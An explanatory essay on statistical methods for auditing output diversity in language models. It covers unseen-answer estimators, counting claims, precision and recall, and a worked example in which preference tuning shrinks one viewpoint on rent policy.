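Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). The estimate stayed close to the true unseen share in simulations reported in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025).

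A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of categories. With S categories observed and f₂ of them appearing exactly twice, it gives

total ≈ S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

Suppose a model names one cause of rising rents in each of 200 answers. The answers contain 30 different causes, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice. Causes not yet seen would make up about 12/200 = 6% of the model's answers, and Chao's formula estimates the total number of causes at about 30 + (12 × 11)/(2 × 7) = 39. Because the formula tends to underestimate, more sampling would probably turn up at least nine more causes.

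Both estimates depend heavily on the labels. If five of the 12 causes seen only once are rewordings of common ones, 25 causes remain and f₁ drops to 7. The unseen share falls to 3.5%, and the estimated number of unseen causes falls from nine to three. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses Chao's formula to estimate how many useful prompt fragments its search has missed. It notes that such estimates cover only what the same sampling process would eventually find. A different prompt or temperature could produce other causes.

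Projecting far beyond the sample is riskier. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a smoothed Good–Turing method to 1,000 answers to each of two open-ended prompts. They estimated that most models had shown only about 23% of the different answers they could give. This estimate projects to 100 times as many further answers as the sample contained. The method did well on held-out data, but they tested it only on names of theorems and diseases, and only up to three times as many further answers. An auditor can reasonably use f₁/n to compare the tails of two models, but shouldn't certify range from estimates of unseen answers.

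### Counting claims instead of answers

When one answer contains several arguments, an auditor has to count something smaller than whole answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) counts claims. The researchers used 200 prompt templates, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, for each of 155 topics and collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models. Llama 3.1 70B split the answers into 70 million claims. A program then grouped claims that entail each other, and the researchers computed the effective number of different claims for each model and topic.

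People rated samples of the claims and the groups, and the researchers used these ratings to check an LLM judge that rated many more. The judge gave the groups an average of 4.17 out of 5 for having a claim in common. It found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims it checked belonged in a group.

The same number of claims can cover most of a narrow model's range and only a small part of a broad model's. Wright and colleagues correct for this by estimating each sample's coverage, the probability that another claim from the same model would belong to a group already seen:

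coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

For the 200 causes of rising rents, coverage is 94%. Each model's sample is then reduced at random until its coverage matches that of the least complete sample.

The effective number of claims increased over about three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average, 2,621 per topic, more than five times GPT-4o's. The average for Google search results, using up to 40 web pages, was 3,110. Letting models consult search results raised their diversity, and large models were less diverse than small ones. When the researchers measured the average embedding similarity of whole answers instead, the effects of search and model size disappeared, as did most of the improvement over time.

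These results compare released models, so they don't show what preference tuning did to any of them. The count also includes false claims. A model that invented a different date for the same event in every answer would get a higher count, so an audit that counts claims needs a fact check as its quality filter.

### Precision and recall against a reference

Image researchers often separate quality from variety by comparing generated examples with a reference set. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, adapted the method to text. If P is the reference distribution and Q the model's,

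precision = the share of Q that lies where P has any probability

recall = the share of P that lies where Q has any probability

Suppose a model is compared with a newspaper that covers only sports and world news. If the model writes only well-formed sports reports, it has high precision and low recall. If it covers both subjects and adds business news, it has high recall but lower precision.

Nobody knows where a distribution has any probability, so Le Bronnec and colleagues estimate it from samples. They embed 4,000 texts from the model and 4,000 reference texts, then draw a ball around each text, just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest neighbour from the same source. Recall is the share of reference texts inside at least one of the model's balls, and precision is the share of the model's texts inside at least one reference ball. When they had models continue passages of web text,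 the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral had higher precision and lower recall than their base models.

Part of that fall in recall may be harmless, because web text contains much that an assistant shouldn't write. For an audit, the developer could instead use acceptable answers from the comparison model as the reference. An isolated output from the model can still inflate recall, because the radius of its ball is the distance to its fourth neighbour, which can be so large that the ball includes reference texts quite unlike anything the model wrote.

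Recall also gives little weight to rare categories. If the balls matched the viewpoints exactly, the tuned model in the traffic example would have a recall of 0.95, because the two lost viewpoints made up 5% of the reference. If the model still gave each of them once in a thousand answers, recall could be 1. An auditor should report recall together with each viewpoint's share.

### One audit from start to finish

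Suppose a developer wants to claim that preference tuning kept a model's default range of viewpoints on the question "What is the one thing our city should do about rising rents?" The comparison model is the same model after SFT but before preference tuning. The auditor collects 300 answers from residents in supervised sessions and 200 pilot answers from the comparison model. These suggest four viewpoints. The rarest, leaving rents alone, makes up about 5% of the pilot answers. Before sampling the tuned model, the auditor and the developer agree that every viewpoint must keep at least half the share it had in the comparison model's answers.

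Seeing a 5% viewpoint once with 95% probability takes only 59 answers, but showing that it kept half its share takes far more. The auditor will divide the new share p₂ by the old share p₁ and compute 95% limits for the ratio. With n answers per model, these are approximately

(p₂/p₁) · exp(±1.96 · √[ (1 − p₁)/(n·p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n·p₂) ])

If the share stays at 5%, about 830 answers per model give a 90% chance that the lower limit is above 0.5. The auditor decides to collect 1,000 usable answers from each model, meaning coherent answers with a clear recommendation. This takes 1,136 attempts with the SFT model and 1,020 with the tuned one, both at temperature 1 with no system prompt.

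An LLM judge that played no part in training labels the answers. Two people who don't know which model wrote an answer check 300 at random, as well as every answer that the judge labelled as leaving rents alone. This extra check matters because a judge that wrongly put 1% of the other answers in that group would add about ten false cases per model. After corrections, every usable answer fits one of the four viewpoints, which is tidier than a real audit would be:

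| Recommendation | After SFT | After preference tuning | Ratio (95% limits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow more building | 52.0% | 43.0% | 0.83 (0.75–0.91) |
| Cap rents | 30.0% | 33.0% | 1.10 (0.97–1.25) |
| Build public housing | 13.0% | 22.8% | 1.75 (1.44–2.14) |
| Leave rents alone | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.24 (0.13–0.45) |

The claim fails because the last viewpoint, that the city should leave rents alone, has lost about three quarters of its share, and even the upper limit of its ratio is below 0.5. This viewpoint is hard to dismiss as a stray answer, since 27 of the 300 residents (9%) in the human baseline also held it. Despite this loss, the effective number of viewpoints hardly moves, from 3.05 to 3.06, and the probability that two answers differ rises from 0.62 to 0.65.

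For the steered test, the auditor asks each model to argue for each viewpoint 100 times. The tuned model's worst result is 94 suitable answers out of 100, for leaving rents alone, with 95% limits of 88% and 97%. The SFT model managed 91 on the same request. The developer can therefore say:

"On this question, at temperature 1 and with no system prompt, the tuned model gave three of the four listed viewpoints at least half as often as the SFT model did. The fourth, that rents should be left alone, fell from 5.0% of answers to 1.2%. When asked to argue for any one of the four, the tuned model did so in at least 94 of 100 answers."

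If the last viewpoint had kept its 5%, the lower limit of its ratio would have been 0.68, and the developer could have said that all four viewpoints kept at least half their share. Neither statement covers other questions or the variety of reasons given for each viewpoint. A claim about housing policy in general would need many questions drawn from a defined pool. The confidence limits would then have to account for the choice of questions, for example by resampling them, as Parikh did with the categories in the one-word census.

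### Costs and blind spots

The audit of one question took nearly 3,000 model answers, 300 residents and several hours of reading. Counting claims is more expensive. Wright and colleagues made about 744 million entailment comparisons with a small model and estimated that the same work would have cost about $44,640 with GPT-5. A developer with a limited budget can still do a proper audit by covering fewer questions and making a narrower claim.

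A fixed list of categories can't reveal the loss of something nobody listed. If the SFT model had sometimes suggested moving jobs to other towns, and the auditor had filed this under "allow more building", the table would not have shown whether the tuned model still suggested it. People should read a sample of answers from each category and every answer that fits no category. If they find a new category, the auditor should add it and relabel both models' answers.

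If people use chatbots to write their answers, as the critics in the metaphor dispute suspected, the human baseline becomes more like the models' output and hides the narrowing. Supervised sessions reduce this risk but cost more and reach fewer people. Older records, such as the word norms in the one-word census, avoid this problem, but they exist for few questions and may reflect outdated opinions.

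An LLM judge can share the habits of the model it is judging. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that judges prefer text resembling their own and that their ratings change with the wording of the instructions. A judge from another developer helps, but it may have learned from similar data. The paper proposes collecting human similarity judgments on matched sets of answers, then testing which automatic measure agrees best with them. It calls for using real users' open-ended prompts with many answers to each, at a scale earlier tests didn't reach.

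Outsiders usually can't sample the earlier checkpoints of closed models, so they can show that a finished model is narrower than people or than another model, but not that preference tuning made it so. They may not control the sampling either, since Parikh notes that some providers don't apply the temperature a user requests. The developer could give an independent auditor access to the checkpoint from before preference tuning. Without that access, outsiders have to trust the developer's figures in the left-hand column of a table like the one above.

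### Cheap scores as alarms

Labelling thousands of answers at every checkpoint is impractical, but computing a diversity score takes seconds. A developer can score answers to the same prompts throughout training and have people read the answers whenever a score changes sharply. To set a limit, the developer could draw 20 separate samples from the comparison model, score each one, and use the lowest score. Even if nothing changed, about one check in 21 would fall below that limit by chance.

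A sharp rise in a diversity score is also worth checking, because nonsense or long lists can cause one. Several scores are more useful than one here, because a disagreement between them, like the one on Olmo 3's stories, is a good reason to read the answers.

For short answers, the exact matching used in the one-word census also takes few resources. Parikh estimated the census's noise by comparing two halves of the same model's answers. A developer can do the same for any score before deciding how large a change must be to matter.

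Developers can also use quick-to-compute scores to find the prompts that most need labelling, or to reject a training run that has plainly collapsed. They should still run the audit when no alarm goes off. In the rent example, an alarm based on the effective number of viewpoints would not have gone off.
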